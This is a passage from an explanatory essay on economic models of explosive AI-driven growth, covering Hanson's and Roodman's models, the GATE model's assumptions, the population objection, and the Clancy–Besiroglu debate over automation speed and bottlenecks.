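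Erdil and Besiroglu recount that Robin Hanson, an academic economist, tried something similar in 2001, when he put machine intelligence into a standard growth model. In the model, AI is expensive at first and does only the tasks where it has the greatest advantage over people, but eventually it does most jobs. With inputs that Erdil and Besiroglu describe as conservative, growth rises from 4.3% a year to about the rate at which computing improves, which Hanson set at 40%. His conventional equations produced explosive growth because he assumed that computers would keep improving quickly and would end up doing nearly all the work.

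### Slow automation and strong bottlenecks in the EA-origin models

The reverse exchange gives the EA-origin models a sceptic's inputs. In *GATE*, these would be a lower elasticity between tasks, higher adjustment costs, tighter hardware limits and more computation needed for full automation. The model also allows for scarce energy and the heat that very large amounts of computing would release. In an optional setting, the planner undervalues AI research because many of its benefits go to others, and so invests too little in it.

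All of these changes slow automation or weaken its effects. A high enough computation requirement could postpone full automation beyond any date of interest. GATE might then predict slower growth than economists do, because it leaves out productivity growth that doesn't come from AI.

A simpler calculation, based on a claim by Tamay Besiroglu, shows how large the effect of such inputs could be. Besiroglu made the claim in *The Great Inflection?* (2023), a debate with the economist Matt Clancy that they conducted in writing over several months. He argued that a few tasks beyond AI's reach would not prevent explosive growth, and that a sceptic would need something like 25% of tasks to resist automation. Even then, he said, automating the rest could raise output by one or two orders of magnitude, and growth would probably still be explosive if the change took decades rather than a century.

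The weak-link formula can check this. Suppose machines do three quarters of all tasks in unlimited amounts, and the people who did them move to the remaining quarter, where there are now four times as many workers per task. If σ is the elasticity between tasks, output is multiplied by

4^(1/(1−σ))

Spreading the gain evenly over different periods gives the following extra growth.

| Elasticity between tasks | Total gain | Over 10 years | Over 30 years | Over 100 years |
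|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | 7 times | 22% a year | 6.8% a year | 2.0% a year |
| 0.5 | 16 times | 32% a year | 9.7% a year | 2.8% a year |
| 0.6 (GATE's default) | 32 times | 41% a year | 12% a year | 3.5% a year |

At least the lower end of Besiroglu's estimate of the gain holds at GATE's elasticity, but not quite at Jones and Tonetti's. His claim about timing looks too strong. In the debate, explosive growth means at least ten times the average of the past century, or about 20% a year, for at least a decade. If the gain were spread evenly over the transition, automation would have to take less than 11 to 19 years, depending on the elasticity, for growth to reach that rate. A longer transition could still include an explosive decade, because the last tasks to be automated add the most.

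The calculation assumes that machines can produce without limit and that everyone can retrain, which raises the estimate, but it leaves out any effect of AI on research, which lowers it. Still, if people keep a quarter of tasks and automating the rest takes a century, the same reasoning that supports explosive growth gives an extra 2% to 3.5% a year. That would double or triple the usual growth of output per person, which is more than most of the economists in the survey expect.

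### Which history to extend

Forecasters have no direct measurements of inputs such as the speed of automation, so they rely on one of the two historical records that Davidson contrasts. The first is steady growth of about 2% a year in rich countries, which lasted through electrification, the rise of the chemical industry and the spread of computers. The second is the long acceleration of world output.

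In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a curve to 2,000 years of world population and extended it. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, a date they evidently chose as a joke. The population growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved.

The economist Michael Kremer explained the curve in 1993, using population estimates going back a million years. He argued that more people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. In 2000, Hanson did the first analysis of economic output, rather than population, over such a long period.

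#### Roodman's model

The most careful version came from inside effective altruism. Writing for Open Philanthropy, Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, modelled world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Without its random element, the core of such a model is a single equation:

growth rate of output = a × Y^B

Here Y is world output, and a and B are constants estimated from the data. If B is zero, growth is steady. If B is above zero, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, and output reaches infinity on a particular date.

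Roodman added random shocks, using mathematics that economists use to price stock options. In his model, a plague or a run of inventions changes everything that follows, so the same equation can produce many different histories. In one simulation the economy explodes by 3000 BCE, and in others it still hasn't by 5000 CE. He fitted the model to historical data and ran it forward 10,000 times from 2019. In those runs, the median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69. Roodman (2026) still gives 2047 as the median.

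Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, because new technologies take time to spread, but this delay doesn't rule out enormous growth. In another version of the model, a growing economy uses up natural resources, and the explosion turns into a collapse. He therefore takes the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could grow or shrink sharply. If there is another explosion, he considers AI the most plausible cause.

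He also explains why the model is closer to ordinary economics than it looks. Robert Solow's standard growth model lets people invest output in capital but assumes that technology improves at a fixed rate, which builds steady growth into the result. Roodman lets people invest in technology too. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If all four double, output quadruples, because there is twice as much labour, capital and skill, and technology makes each unit twice as productive. Four times the output allows four times the investment, so in the next generation each input grows by four units instead of one, from two to six, and output rises ninefold, to 36.

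#### How well the long record fits

The extremely small chance of no explosion and Roodman's range both depend on the equation being right, and he found problems when he checked it. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than at least 90% of the model's simulations from earlier data, so industrialisation seems to have been more than a continuation of the trend. All four observations since 1990 were unusually low.

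Recent growth has fallen well short of Roodman's fitted curve. The figures he gives for the curve imply that output is proportional to 1/(2047 − year)^1.8, which makes the growth rate about 1.8 divided by the number of years left until 2047. On that curve, the world economy should have been growing by about 6% a year in 2019 and should be growing by 8% to 9% in 2026. It actually doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average of 3.7% a year. Explosive growth in the 2040s is still possible, but it would now require a sharp break with recent growth, which the smooth curve was supposed to make unnecessary.

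The early data are also weak. Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so researchers mostly estimate output by multiplying estimated population by a few hundred dollars. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population figures many researchers use, joked that they had occasionally pulled numbers "out of the sky."

A model's good fit to the data also doesn't show what caused the growth. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* finds faster-than-exponential growth in world population and output, but also in the Dow Jones share index since 1790. More people having more ideas is at best a partial explanation for the growth of the index.

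#### The population objection

Because early output was mostly population, the acceleration may have ended when population growth slowed. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) separates the two by writing world output as

G = N × (m + S)

where N is population, m is the $400 a year that a person needs to survive, and S is whatever a person produces beyond that. In the year 1 there were about 231 million people producing $444 each, so S was only $44. The paper points out that world output would have followed an accelerating curve even if S had never increased, because population was accelerating by itself.

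Roodman's model assumes that more output still leads to more people, although this stopped being true in rich countries around 1880. Without that assumption, the long-run record gives no reason to expect explosive growth in an economy where people do the work. Davidson accepts this, and argues that one theory explains both the long acceleration in growth and its end, because growth accelerated only as long as extra output could produce extra workers.

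If he is right, neither record can settle what AI will do. The long record supports explosive growth only if AI systems can take the place of additional people, which is the point in dispute. The record of steady 2% growth comes from a period when no machine could do a researcher's or a manager's whole job, so it can't show what would happen if one could. It does show that growth can stay steady through a great deal of partial automation, so it is the better guide for someone who expects AI to keep automating only parts of jobs.

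### The Clancy–Besiroglu debate

Clancy and Besiroglu set aside the usual disagreement about AI by assuming that it could do most or all of the tasks people do, including running companies and designing experiments. Under that assumption, Besiroglu gave explosive growth a 65% chance, and Clancy gave it 10% to 20%.

Clancy, the sceptic, worked at Open Philanthropy, and Besiroglu was at Epoch AI and MIT. They largely accepted the same growth theory. In a note to readers in *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?*, Clancy says that "some pretty mainstream models" imply the claim he doubts. Besiroglu thought it about 80% likely that such AI would arrive this century. Multiplying this by his 65% gives 52%, close to the even odds in his review with Erdil. Multiplying the same 80% by Clancy's percentages gives 8% to 16%.

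#### Past automation

Clancy agreed that growth had accelerated before and that several East Asian economies had sustained double-digit growth while catching up with richer countries. His main evidence against another acceleration was the history of automation. Machines replaced dockworkers, assembly-line workers and people who did calculations by hand. As wages rose, firms had stronger reasons to automate the remaining work. They also spent more on research, yet growth stayed at about 2%.

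He explained this with a verbal version of the weak-link model, in which each research task needs 1% more work every year because the easier ideas have already been found. If machines take over 1% of the tasks each year and people move to the remaining ones, the two effects cancel out and growth stays steady.

Besiroglu replied that past automation came in small pieces, each requiring costly changes elsewhere, whereas AI could take over many tasks at once. Investment can also expand computing power much faster than it can expand the supply of engineers. He expected computing power to grow from enough to automate 20% of tasks to enough to automate 90% within a few decades.

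Clancy's model can take his forecast as an input. If the human share of research tasks falls from 80% to 10%, there are eight times as many people for each remaining task, so research could go up to eight times as fast. If this takes 20 years and tasks get 1% harder each year, growth rises from 2% to about 13%. Automating 95% of tasks instead of 90% would raise growth to 26%. The calculation assumes that research organisations use AI as soon as the computing power exists and that everyone can retrain. Growth would also be lower if faster progress used up the easy ideas sooner.

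With Besiroglu's pace of automation, Clancy's model gives growth several times as fast as today's. Whether that growth counts as explosive depends on the last few tasks. Their disagreement about past automation is therefore mostly about speed, which can't be inferred from the past if AI differs from earlier machines in the way Besiroglu says.

#### A billion little bottlenecks

Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow AI down. Crops need time to grow, and diseases need time to progress before a trial can show whether a drug works. A robot may have to learn a trade as slowly as an apprentice if nobody has recorded how to do it. Many professions require a licence, and people may want human judges and live musicians. Some of the new intelligence would go into contests that produce nothing overall, such as rival advertising campaigns.

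Besiroglu answered several of these points separately. He argued that engineers could test a hundred rocket designs at once instead of launching one a year and learning from each explosion. Better simulations could replace some experiments, and AI's enormous value would give people strong reasons to change or evade restrictive rules. He thought regulation might still hold growth down, but wasn't confident that it would.

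Clancy replied that no single obstacle had to be decisive, since different ones would slow different industries. Prices would collapse in any industry without obstacles, and that industry would shrink as a share of the economy, as Baumol described. This argument is better than any one item on his list, but it is hard to test. Neither of them estimated how much of the economy the obstacles would cover, and the earlier calculation suggests that this share matters a great deal.

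#### How far to trust the models

Clancy's deepest doubt was whether growth models still apply so far from the conditions economists built them to explain. A simplification that is harmless at 2% growth might be badly wrong at 20%. He suggested that if pure reasoning can't predict a transformed economy, then AI, which supplies more reasoning, may also have less effect than its proponents expect.

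Distrust of the models is a good reason to avoid extreme probabilities, but it isn't by itself a reason to choose a low one. To arrive at 10% or 20%, Clancy also had to believe that most possible paths don't lead to explosive growth, which he said he suspected. Besiroglu thought anything from 25% to 75% was reasonable, so the bottom of his range was only five points above the top of Clancy's.

People can expect explosive growth without expecting it soon. The Dwarkesh Podcast later introduced Erdil and Besiroglu as people who put their AI timelines at 2045 or later and found an intelligence explosion implausible, yet were convinced that explosive economic growth was coming. By then they had founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Timelines also vary among colleagues. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Erdil and a coworker forecast major milestones, such as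 sustained GDP growth above 5%, and one puts them two or three times as far away as the other does.

At the end of the debate, Clancy proposed that he and Besiroglu meet again when GDP per person had tripled. That would take about 55 years at 2% growth and six years at 20%.
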